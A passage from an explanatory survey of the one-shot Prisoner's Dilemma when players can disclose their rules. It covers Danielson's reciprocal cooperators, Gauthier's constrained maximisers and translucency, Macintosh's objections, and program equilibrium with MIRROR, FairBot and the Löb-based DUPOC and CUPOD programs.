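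The payoffs support part of this answer. Suppose half the population are unconditional cooperators, 30% are either conditional or reciprocal cooperators, and 20% are defectors. Every rule is visible, and each player meets each type in proportion to its share of the population.

| Type | Share | Average if the 30% are conditional cooperators | Average if the 30% are reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
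| Unconditional cooperators | 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Conditional or reciprocal cooperators | 30% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Defectors | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Defectors do best in the first population but score lower than the reciprocal cooperators in the second. A defector gets one point more than a conditional cooperator does from each unconditional cooperator it meets, and one point less from each conditional cooperator, so defectors score higher whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. They have no such advantage over reciprocal cooperators, because both get 3 points from each unconditional cooperator, and reciprocal cooperators also get 2 from each other.

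But conditional cooperators wouldn't necessarily sustain defectors forever. Axelrod followed his tournaments with an evolutionary simulation, in which successful strategies became more common. If each type's share here grows or shrinks each generation in proportion to its average payoff, defectors in the first population rise to about 33% in the sixth generation. By then they have depleted the unconditional cooperators, who are outnumbered by conditional ones. Defectors then decline, falling below 1% by the twentieth generation, when unconditional cooperators make up about 14% of the population and conditional cooperators nearly all the rest. In the second population, unconditional cooperators have almost disappeared by the fourth generation, and defectors are below 1% by the ninth.

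In this example, both kinds of cooperator eliminate the defectors, but reciprocal cooperators do it faster, and conditional cooperators leave some unconditional cooperators alive. Danielson's argument is stronger about what happens after the defectors are gone. Unconditional and conditional cooperators then all get 2, so the unconditional ones can become more common by chance. If they came to outnumber the conditional cooperators, a new defector would do better than anyone else. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting any unconditional cooperators who appear.

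That protection harms the players who are exploited. Two players who both cooperate get 4 points between them, while a reciprocal cooperator and its victim get only 3. In the starting populations above, players average 1.74 points overall with conditional cooperators and 1.59 with reciprocal ones.

Philipps thinks the defence fails once real people replace the rabbits and foxes, because it would then mean getting rid of careless people to reduce swindlers' profits, or removing asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He sees a similar pattern in Jeremy Bentham's book defending usury, in which Bentham argued that usurers do society good by shaking people out of their sluggishness. Liberals influenced by the book got criminal penalties for usury abolished in Germany. The criminal code of 1871 didn't mention usury at first, but it was soon added. Philipps concludes from such cases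 that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

This has less force if the victims can change. A customer can learn to bargain, though a rabbit can't stop being prey, and an unconditional cooperator that adopted a conditional rule would get 2 from a reciprocal cooperator instead of 0. Danielson's players can copy each other's principles, and according to *Rational Choice for Machines*, he argues towards the end of his book that a player's interests depend above all on how it chooses its principles. This is a reasonable reply for players who can revise their rules, but not for those who can't, or who cooperate unconditionally because they think it right.

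Philipps also doubts that exploiting unconditional cooperators is always the more rational policy. Bargaining takes time, and he cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores succeeded by offering everyone the lowest feasible price, so customers didn't need to haggle. He adds that two reciprocal cooperators have good reason to distrust each other, because it is too risky for either to cooperate first with a player so ready to exploit. Without his default rule for players of the same type, the last column of the table above would overstate how well reciprocal cooperators do, and they might gain nothing by revealing their rules to each other.

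In his review, Danielson cited some support from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who claimed that a social contract can be stable only if its members punish defection and treat anyone who doesn't join in the punishment as a defector. Unconditional cooperators never punish, so they would count as defectors under such a contract. But Danielson didn't favour reciprocal cooperation, the stricter rule, everywhere. The same review notes that he had argued for a version of conditional cooperation instead in Axelrod's repeated games.

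Danielson's later work moved away from searching for a single best rule. In an encyclopedia article on artificial morality, he wrote that his early work had expected ethics to achieve what game theory considers impossible, and that later researchers had lowered that expectation. He still thought that simulations and experiments favoured reciprocity and fairness over altruism. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson 2002) discusses work by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan in which a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure, so the exploitative kind isn't the only one that can last.

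The dispute also affects what reciprocal cooperators should reveal. Philipps describes a rule for players who share Gauthier's view, under which they defect against reciprocal cooperators and cooperate with everyone else. A reciprocal cooperator gets 1 if it reveals itself to such a player, and 3 if it conceals its rule and is treated like everyone else. The disapproving player could remove this advantage only by also defecting against players whose rules it doesn't know, and the reciprocal cooperator would then get 1 whether or not it revealed its rule. Reciprocal cooperators therefore have reason to reveal themselves only to partners who are willing to overlook how they treat others.

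## Agents who recognise each other imperfectly and may change their minds

So far, each player's rule has been either fully visible or fully hidden, and players who revealed a rule have had to follow it. Neither assumption fits people very well, because they sometimes misjudge each other and can go back on what they sincerely meant to do. Gauthier addressed the first difficulty in *Morals by Agreement* by working out how accurate the players' impressions of each other need to be. Macintosh's criticism of Gauthier concerns the second.

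### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes people for breaking agreements. At the payoffs used here, a penalty of more than 1 point for defecting on a cooperator would be enough, because it would leave the defector with less than 2. But enforcement has costs of its own, as Gauthier noted in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), a lecture he gave while finishing the book. He wanted a reason to cooperate that would hold without enforcement.

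He compares two kinds of player. A **straightforward maximiser** takes the action with the highest payoff for itself, given what it expects the others to do. It always defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is the defector of the earlier sections. A **constrained maximiser** will do its part in a joint plan that is nearly fair and nearly optimal, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. The only such plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here is mutual cooperation.

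A constrained maximiser is therefore a kind of conditional cooperator, but less cautious than the one in the earlier sections, which cooperates only once it knows the other player will. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that a constrained maximiser estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, then compares the expected payoff from cooperating with the payoff from mutual defection, rather than with what it could get by defecting itself. If the other player will cooperate with probability k, cooperating is worth 2k and mutual defection is worth 1, so a constrained maximiser cooperates whenever k is above one half.

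Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out two arguments that Gauthier considers about whether to be a constrained maximiser. Let p be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. The first argument assumes that the other player's choice doesn't depend on one's own disposition. A straightforward maximiser then gets 3 from each constrained maximiser and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2p. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from others of its kind and 1 from everyone else, because it defects when it expects defection. It does worse, with an average of 1 + p.

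The second argument corrects a mistake in the first. Constrained maximisers don't cooperate with players they expect to defect. If everyone's disposition is visible, a straightforward maximiser gets 1 against every opponent, while a constrained maximiser still averages 1 + p.

In his lecture, Gauthier grants that the egoist makes the best choice in every situation he meets, but argues that he meets worse situations because other people respond to the kind of person he is. If the egoist replies that he is only the victim of other people's choices, Gauthier answers that those choices depend partly on how the egoist himself chooses. This argument works only if people can tell what kind of person someone is. Gauthier's cooperator gains from her disposition when she can expect her partner to read her intention correctly, and she would gain nothing from it if nobody could read her.

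### How well the players must recognise each other

Gauthier calls players "translucent" if others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. His calculation needs two probabilities besides p. Let r be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. (Gauthier himself uses p for recognition and r for the share of constrained maximisers.)

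1. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability r and get 2 each. Otherwise both defect and get 1.
2. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakenly cooperates with probability q. It then gets 0 and the other gets 3. Otherwise both defect and get 1.
3. When two straightforward maximisers meet, each gets 1.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability p, so it averages 1 + pr − (1 − p)q. A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2pq. The first is larger when pr is greater than 2pq + (1 − p)q, and dividing both sides by pq gives the condition

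r/q > 2 + (1 − p)/p.

For other payoffs, the condition is r/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − p)/p] × [(P − S)/(R − P)]. When T is 1 and S is 0, this matches the formula that Esmaeili quotes from a 1990 reprint of Gauthier's argument. The first term is the gain from exploiting somebody divided by the gain from cooperation. The second is the victim's loss divided by the gain from cooperation, multiplied by (1 − p)/p, which grows as defectors become more common.

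If half the population are constrained maximisers, r must be more than 3 times q, and if only a tenth are, more than 11 times q. The table shows what happens when r is 0.6 and q is 0.15, a ratio of 4.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| r/q must be greater than | 3 | 11 |
| Average for a constrained maximiser | 1.225 | 0.925 |
| Average for a straightforward maximiser | 1.15 | 1.03 |

To see how demanding these ratios are, suppose that every player judges a stranger's type correctly with the same probability s, and the two players' judgements are independent. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability s². Gauthier counts a constrained maximiser as exploited when she misjudges a defector who has judged her correctly, which has probability s(1 − s). The ratio r/q is therefore s/(1 − s). Players need to be right more than 75% of the time if p is 0.5, and about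 92% of the time if p is 0.1. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, players need to be right about two thirds of the time.

Gauthier leaves out one kind of mistake. A constrained maximiser may recognise another and cooperate, while the other fails to recognise her and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. Suppose each player recognises the other 80% of the time, independently. Both do so in 64% of meetings, neither in 4%, and only one in 32%. Gauthier's calculation treats that 32% as mutual defection and gives constrained maximisers an average of 1.64 from each other. But one of the two gets 3 and the other 0 in those meetings, which is 1.5 on average, so the true figure is 1.8. At these payoffs, the omission makes constrained maximisers look worse than they are. (If a player knew that her partner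 hadn't recognised her, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. Gauthier's figure would then be correct.)

The condition doesn't establish that everyone should be a constrained maximiser. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden stresses that Gauthier proves only a conditional result: constrained maximisation is better if players are translucent enough and enough of them are already constrained maximisers. Gauthier then adds informal claims about how translucent real people are and how many of them are just. Sugden sees signs of strain in this argument because it combines a theory of perfect players with guesses about actual ones. Gauthier accepts that constrained maximisation wouldn't be advantageous "in a world of Fooles". A lone constrained maximiser would average 1 − q there, against 1 for everyone else.

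Franssen also argues that the reasoning may apply only to a single rational player who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff discusses a similar objection. Gauthier insists that players must take account of each other's reasoning, but when they choose their dispositions, he has them treat everyone else's as fixed. If they are all choosing, p depends on what they expect of each other. With r at 0.6 and q at 0.15, constrained maximisation is better when p is above one third. If everyone expects p to be higher than that, everyone has reason to become a constrained maximiser, and if everyone expects it to be lower, nobody does. Either expectation would come true. Gauthier says that choosing a disposition is only a device for asking which one is best to have, but Mintoff thinks that question raises the same difficulty, because answering it still means taking other people's dispositions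 as given.

### What recognition is worth to each type

The objection about choosing dispositions matters less for disclosure, which concerns players who already have a rule. In the formula for a constrained maximiser's average, r appears only in the term pr. Each unit of increase in r therefore raises that average by p(R − P), which is p at these payoffs. A straightforward maximiser, whose average is 1 + 2pq, gains nothing from a higher r. If disclosure raises r from 0.6 to 1, constrained maximisers gain 0.2 when they make up half the population and 0.04 when they make up a tenth.

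Disclosure thus has the same kind of value as in the two-player game, where revealing gained a point with the probability that the partner also revealed. But constrained maximisers may still do worse than defectors even if they get better at recognising each other. When p is 0.1 and q is 0.15, raising r to 1 lifts their average from 0.925 to 0.965, still below the defector's 1.03. For constrained maximisation to do better, q would have to fall below one eleventh, or about 0.09, which requires players to get better at spotting defectors. According to Esmaeili, Gauthier considers it irrational to neglect this skill, because constraint can then look like a mistake when the actual fault is failing to detect insincerity.

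Disclosure could even raise q. In Gauthier's definition, a defector exploits constrained maximisers whom they have recognised. A defector who defects against everyone doesn't need to recognise anybody first, but one who can choose whom to deal with may look for players who have revealed a cooperative rule. A constrained maximiser gains p for each unit by which r rises and loses 1 − p for each unit by which q rises. If p is 0.5, revealing is worthwhile as long as r rises by more than q does. If p is 0.1, r must rise by more than nine times as much as q. Raising r from 0.6 to 1 would then gain 0.04, which is less than the 0.045 lost if q rose from 0.15 to 0.2.

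A conditional cooperator that cooperates only on proof it has checked avoids this danger. It never mistakenly cooperates with a defector, so q is 0 and being easy to recognise doesn't expose it to exploitation. Its average is 1 + pr, compared with 1 for a defector, so its rule is better if there is any chance of mutual recognition.

Under Gauthier's own definition, constrained maximisers can make concealment worthwhile, just as trusting players do. Suppose that players know that more than half the population are constrained maximisers, and that each constrained maximiser expects the others to cooperate with strangers. Each then thinks an unknown player more likely than not to cooperate, and so cooperates with unknown players itself. A concealed defector in such a population averages 1 + 2p, which is more than 2. The translucency calculation avoids this result by assuming that constrained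 maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect, and disclosure is worthwhile only if they are that cautious.

### Giving a guarantee and acting on it

Even perfect recognition reveals only what a player is disposed to do when the other player looks. Macintosh therefore separates giving a guarantee, which he calls Intending, from cooperating afterwards, which he calls Acting. He summarises Gauthier's argument in three steps:

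1. It pays to have the disposition, so it is rational to acquire it.
2. It is rational to act on an intention that was rational to form.
3. It is therefore rational to cooperate.

Macintosh argues against the second step using Gauthier's own standard, on which an action is rational if it comes from the disposition that benefits the agent most. The best disposition changes during the game, because a visible cooperative disposition leads the partner to cooperate but can't influence him once he has chosen.

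| | Keep the cooperative disposition | Switch to a defector's disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the partner chooses, if he can see the disposition | 2 | 1 |
| After the partner has cooperated | 2 | 3 |

So by Gauthier's standard, a player about to act should switch and then defect. An informed partner would foresee this and defect as well. This also affects the first problem, because it makes little sense for players to intend something they know they will have reason not to do. An earlier paper, *Two Gauthiers?* (Macintosh 1989), gives the example of a player who moves second and can defect without penalty. But the objection applies whenever a player's disposition can no longer affect what the partner does, including when both choose in secret. Macintosh mentions that Mark Vorobej had made similar objections to Gauthier's view of nuclear retaliation, where an intention to strike back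 is useful before an attack but may be pointless to carry out afterwards.

If the objection succeeds and nothing else makes players follow their rules, disclosure is pointless, since two conditional cooperators receive a payoff of 1 each whether or not they reveal. A player who conceals while the other reveals also gains nothing, so the choice of whether to reveal isn't a second dilemma.

To show that players have reason to disclose their rules, a reply must establish that a partner who has read a player's rule can count on the player to follow it, whether or not following it is rational.

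### Whether an action inherits the rationality of a disposition

Gauthier answers that we should judge dispositions by what they gain us, and actions by the dispositions they come from. On his view, a player who cooperates is acting rationally even though she knows she would gain more at that moment by defecting, because her disposition was the best one to have. Macintosh cites a defence of this view by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who argues that players who judge each action separately end up as defectors and get less than they could have. Campbell concludes that a theory on which people should maximise must apply first to dispositions, or it will defeat its own purpose.

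Macintosh replies that this only moves the paradox, because the players would now have the best dispositions but would choose actions that aren't the best available. He also finds no argument in Gauthier for changing the standard between choosing a disposition and choosing an action. Gauthier defines rationality as satisfying one's *present* preferences, and at the moment of acting the player still prefers to defect. A player can't follow the advice consistently, since the principle that makes it rational to acquire the disposition later makes it rational to drop it.

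Even if Gauthier is right about rationality, not every player will accept his view, and a partner can't tell from a disclosed rule alone whether a player reasons like the Foole or like Gauthier. Disclosure would help only if players could also show that they accept Gauthier's theory and will act on it when tempted to defect. A constrained maximiser needn't be certain that its partner will follow through. If it puts the chance at 70%, cooperating is worth 1.4, more than the 1 from mutual defection. But a more cautious conditional cooperator would still defect, so this reply alone gives disclosure only an uncertain value.

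### Dispositions that the player cannot drop

A second reply is to make the disposition irrevocable. The examples in Macintosh's 1989 paper include innate psychological traits, hypnotic compulsions, strong habits and dead man's switches. Such a mechanism forces the player to cooperate with anyone who has a similar one, whatever she prefers by then. Her partner can therefore rely on her, and both get 2.

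Macintosh agrees that it may be rational to acquire the mechanism, but he objects that a player bound by it would escape if she could, and has merely arranged in advance to behave irrationally. Mintoff's account of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests another limitation. The standard game assumes that players can't literally bind themselves the way Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, so a player who has such a device is no longer in the original dilemma.

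Neither point counts against disclosure. A partner cares about what the player will do, and a mechanism makes that easier to predict than a free choice would. This reply therefore gives the clearest reason for disclosure, though it also adds to what the player must reveal. She must show her rule and also show that she can't remove it, because a player with a removable rule could show the same one. The rule only needs to be fixed until both players have acted.

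Something weaker than a permanent mechanism may be enough if the partner can notice a change of mind in time. *Translucent Players* (2016) models this. A player who intends to cooperate believes that, if she switches to defecting, her partner will notice with probability α and defect too, and that he will otherwise cooperate with probability β. If cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises his by b, it is rational for her to cooperate when αβb is greater than c. With the payoffs used here, c is 1 and b is 2, so αβ must be above one half. His chance of noticing a switch must therefore be above 50% if she is certain that he intends to cooperate, and above 62.5% if she is only 80% sure.

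Here the player remains free to defect and keeps her original preferences. She cooperates because her partner would probably defect if she changed her mind. She has reason to disclose her strategy in this case too, but the disclosure has to continue until he acts. A single look at her rule beforehand wouldn't reveal a later switch, and noticing one wouldn't help him after he had made an irreversible choice.

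### Changing what the players want

Macintosh's own solution removes the temptation instead of restraining it. He builds on the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested that moral people rank the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma differently and described two such rankings. Each pair in the table gives the player's own action first.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, defect |
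| Assurance game | cooperate, cooperate | defect, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, defect |
| Other-regarding | cooperate, cooperate | cooperate, defect | defect, cooperate | defect, defect |

Macintosh argues that a self-interested player has no reason to adopt either other-regarding or assurance preferences. With other-regarding preferences, she would cooperate whatever her partner did, so he could exploit her. Assurance preferences protect her from known defectors, and they work if the players can see each other's actions. But if the actions are secret, each player wants to cooperate only if the other does, and knowing this about each other gives neither a reason to cooperate.

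A player also cannot keep her old preferences and merely act as if she had better ones, because she would have the same reason as before to stop the pretence once her partner had chosen. If she adds a preference about how to act but keeps her old ranking of outcomes, her preferences conflict. Macintosh concludes that the new preferences must replace the old balance of preferences, so that, all things considered, she most wants to cooperate with the right partner.

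An agent with his preferred ranking wants to cooperate with players who have the same preferences, unless she knows or expects that a particular one will defect. Her reason to cooperate depends on her partner's preferences, so neither has to wait to learn what the other does. She defects against everyone else, including unconditional cooperators, as a reciprocal cooperator would.

A simplified version shows how this removes the temptation to defect. Suppose she comes to value the act of cooperating with a like-minded partner at x extra points. If he cooperates, she gets 2 + x by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects by mistake, she gets x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when x is above 1.

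The change also makes sense by her original preferences. Without it, she and her partner would both defect and get 1 each. If both make it and can see that they have, each gets 2 in the original payoffs. If only she makes it, she recognises that he isn't like-minded, defects, and still gets 1. Once she has changed, she has no reason to change back, because she no longer wants to defect on a like-minded partner. Macintosh can therefore say that she maximises at every stage, first by revising her preferences and then by acting on the new ones.

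In *Two Gauthiers?*, Macintosh suggests that this is the best way to understand Gauthier, who sometimes describes the disposition as a mechanism that restrains preferences and sometimes as a moral principle that people have internalised. On his reading, someone who can care about fairness has reason to develop that concern, while someone who can't has reason only to acquire the mechanism. But the reinterpretation has a drawback for Gauthier, because if the player most wants to cooperate, she is no longer constraining herself, and "constrained maximisation" becomes ordinary maximisation with different preferences.

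Macintosh also leaves a puzzle open. The player revises her preferences to get something she originally wanted, such as a shorter prison sentence. But if she has really given up the old preferences, it isn't clear how the shorter sentence satisfies a preference she no longer has.

Revised preferences work as well for disclosure as an irrevocable mechanism, provided that the partner can see them. Macintosh assumes that the players know each other's preferences and know that both are rational. A player who conceals a change in her preferences gets 1, because a like-minded partner won't risk cooperating with her, so she has reason to let him see the change. But the change is hard to prove. A partner may be able to inspect a device and check that it won't come off, but a player who still wants the 3 points has every reason to claim that she values fair dealing, just as a player who no longer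 wants them would.

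## Programs that read each other's code

A computer program follows its code, whereas a person can misstate what she wants or change her mind after others have come to rely on her. If two players leave their decisions to programs, and each program receives the other's code before it acts, each player can check the other's rule and count on the other to follow it. It remains uncertain whether two conditional cooperators who can read each other's rules will cooperate, although the worked examples so far have assumed that they will.

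### Howard's tournament

Howard's 1988 paper describes an imaginary tournament for the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma. He took the idea from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single number. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore thought cooperation in the dilemma was irrational.

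Each program plays every other program exactly once and receives its opponent's text as data. A program can't recognise individual opponents, only their types. Two programs have the same type if they have the same text. A program may keep a record of earlier games, but stored data count as part of its text, so keeping a record changes its type.

One type of program always defects. Another, which Howard calls MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose five copies of each enter. A MIRROR program gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

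If the organisers kept the texts secret, a MIRROR program would never find a match and would always defect, so all ten programs would score 9. Being readable therefore raises each MIRROR program's score by 4 points without lowering the defectors' scores.

A MIRROR program would not gain by being the only one to hide its text. The other four copies would defect against it, so it could score at most 9. It would actually score 5, because MIRROR checks only the opponent's text and would cooperate with the four copies while they defected. A more careful version would also check that its own text was visible.

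The 4 points come from gains that both sides share. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld tells Filan (2026) that firms keep their trading programs secret because stock trading is closer to a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered just as his own was going to press.

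### How a program recognises its own text

It isn't obvious that a program like MIRROR can exist. To compare an opponent's text with its own, it seems to need a complete copy of itself, and that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard's solution is to store only half the text and use it twice:

1. The program consists of a set of instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks.
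2. It checks that the opponent's text begins with the words in the quoted passage.
3. It checks that the rest of the opponent's text is the quoted passage again, this time inside quotation marks.
4. If both checks succeed, the two texts are identical. Otherwise they differ.

The quoted passage doesn't need to contain another copy of itself, because the program can supply the quotation marks. The program in Howard's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC code. The first eighteen lines give instructions, the next eighteen store those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program compares its stored lines with the opponent's first eighteen lines, then adds the word "DATA" to the front of each stored line and compares them with the opponent's next eighteen.

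Later writers usually skip this step and give each program access to its own text. In *Program Equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge write out the version that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. The program receives both texts, compares them in one line of code, and cooperates if they match.

Tennenholtz also introduced the term **program equilibrium** for a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither player gains by submitting a different program. Two MIRROR programs meet this definition. If one player submits MIRROR, the other gets 2 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting any other, because MIRROR then defects.

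Howard argues that two programs could recognise each other by comparing only the parts of their text that deal with the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they differed in everything else. This is his reply to the objection that two identical programs are really one individual and so don't face a true Prisoner's Dilemma. He also describes a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves, which shows that cooperation doesn't require the players to be alike.

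### What happens when the texts differ slightly

In Howard's example, mentioned earlier, a few extra spaces are enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Suppose three of the five MIRROR programs in the tournament have the original text and two have the extra spaces. Each of the three gets 4 points from cooperating with its two copies and 1 point from each of its seven other opponents, for a total of 11. Each of the other two has only one copy to cooperate with, so it scores 10.

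| Texts of the five self-recognising programs | Their scores | Each defector's score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 13 | 9 |
| Four the same, one different | 12 and 9 | 9 |
| Three of one, two of another | 11 and 10 | 9 |
| All different | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, the programs gain nothing from revealing all their code. They face the benign coordination problem described earlier rather than a second dilemma, because no program benefits when another fails to match. Switching one of the two spaced programs to the more common text would raise its score from 10 to 12 and give the three programs already using that text one more point each.

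Players are unlikely to match by chance when there are many possible texts. If two players each pick at random from n equally obvious versions, they match with probability 1/n and average a payoff of 1 + 1/n, which is 1.5 for two versions and 1.01 for a hundred. Oesterheld tells Filan that even the order of the instructions matters, since "if the texts match, cooperate, otherwise defect" isn't the same text as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". He adds that players can sometimes agree on a program beforehand, but that this is hard for people who write more complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

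A program could instead contain a list of source codes and cooperate with any opponent whose code is on it. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer would have to find all the suitable codes in advance and make sure that each would cooperate in return.

A short label would be easier to agree on than a whole program, but also easier to fake. Howard compares this to the "green-beard effect" in biology, where a gene would give its carriers a conspicuous mark and also make them generous to others with the mark. Mutants with the mark but not the generosity can exploit the rest. In his tournament the label is the program itself, so no program can have the label without following the rule.

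### Why reading a rule may not settle what it does

A conditional cooperator wants to know whether the other player will cooperate, and the exact text of the other's program is a poor guide to that. The natural rule would be "cooperate if the other player would cooperate with me, and otherwise defect". When two players with this rule meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it.

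| Outcome | Fits Row's rule? | Fits Column's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | yes | yes |
| Only Row cooperates | no | no |
| Only Column cooperates | no | no |
| Both defect | yes | yes |

Disclosure alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. The premise that two conditional cooperators will cooperate if they know each other's rules needs separate support.

Van der Hoek and colleagues define which outcomes are stable when each player's action is conditional on the other's. Barasz and colleagues object that this doesn't give a program a procedure to follow, because many cases have several consistent outcomes and others have none. For example, no outcome is consistent when one player copies the other's action and the other does the opposite of what the first does.

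If two programs each run the other to see what it does, neither will ever finish. Howard noticed this and required every program in his tournament to answer within a fixed time. If both programs defect when the time runs out, they get 1 each.

MIRROR avoids the circle because it compares texts rather than predicting what its opponent will do. Danielson's selfsame cooperator similarly looks for a particular commitment in the other program. Later work offers two ways to respond to the opponent's behaviour instead of its wording.

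### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It is a conditional cooperator for which knowing what the opponent will do means having a proof of it. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets a payoff of 0.

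Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. They seem to face the same circle as before, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

1. Suppose there were a proof of M. Each FairBot could then prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate, and M would be true.
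2. Step 1 follows from the programs' texts, so the system of logic can prove the statement "if M has a proof, then M is true". This doesn't yet show that M has a proof.
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever such a system can prove "if M has a proof, then M is true", it can also prove M.
4. M therefore has a proof. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates, and both get 2.

The third step is strange because a consistent system of this kind can't prove that every statement it proves is true, even though this seems trivial. Such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

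*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why the theorem holds in this case. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself, so let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, the programs will cooperate."

1. If S had a proof, the system could confirm that the proof exists. Together with S, this would give it a proof that the programs will cooperate.
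2. The programs cooperate once they find a proof of cooperation. So if S had a proof, they would cooperate.
3. That is exactly what S states, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of S.
4. Since S has a proof, the programs cooperate.

The argument is valid, though in a sense circular. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on forever. But the self-referring sentence makes a finite proof possible.

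Real programs can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most k characters. They call the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Two DUPOCs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplies the version of Löb's theorem that this result requires.

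### Why it matters what the program tries to prove

CUPOD, the opposite program, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other and get 1 each, even though CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates with opponents it can't understand. The same reasoning applies, since a proof that both defect would make both defect, and so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

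Neither program refers to the payoffs. Oesterheld explains to Filan that two programs that each do action A only if they can prove that the other does A would both do A, whether A was the good action or the bad one. A player therefore has to choose a program that looks for the outcome the player wants.

Here, disclosure harms both players. If two CUPODs can't read each other's text, neither can prove anything about the other, so both cooperate and get 2. If they reveal their texts, they each get 1. Critch and colleagues suggest that some institutions likewise cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. They advise institutions about to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. As with the trusting players considered earlier, generosity towards unknown players undermines the case for disclosure.

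Two CUPODs with secret texts would also be easy to exploit, since a constant defector would get 3 from each. A DUPOC can exploit a CUPOD even when their texts are public. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for a specific system of logic in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. So if the two programs meet with the same search limit, they must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 3 and the CUPOD 0.

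### What proof search requires

Players who rely on proofs don't have to agree on a text, but they do need, among other things, a long enough search. Critch and colleagues describe a CUPOD facing a constant defector. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it can't write down even the obvious proof that its opponent will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

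A program that searches for a proof by checking every possible string in alphabetical order may need far too much computation, because the time required grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues suggest that the program could start with the proof known to work for two DUPOCs and then finish almost at once. But a ready-made proof is less likely to fit the more the two programs differ, so a common format regains some of its advantage. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, which may help.

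Proof search also requires code that the programs can reason about, so a player benefits from disclosure only if others can understand its program as well as see it. If a player reveals a tangled program, a DUPOC may be unable to prove that the program will cooperate, and will then defect even if the program does cooperate. The player gets no more than if it had revealed nothing, and gets 0 if its program cooperates. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example of programs about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

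Critch and colleagues imagine a signed "cooperative affidavit" between two human institutions. Representatives of the institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, attach their findings, and sign a prediction that both will cooperate. If each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling. The affidavit isn't a contract and doesn't penalise anyone, so it works only because both institutions have already adopted and disclosed these policies.

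A variant of FairBot doesn't always need Löb's theorem. It looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. When it meets a copy of itself, both halves of that statement describe the same program cooperating, so the proof is immediate. Oesterheld tells Filan that adding a few spaces to the copy's code makes the proof only slightly harder.

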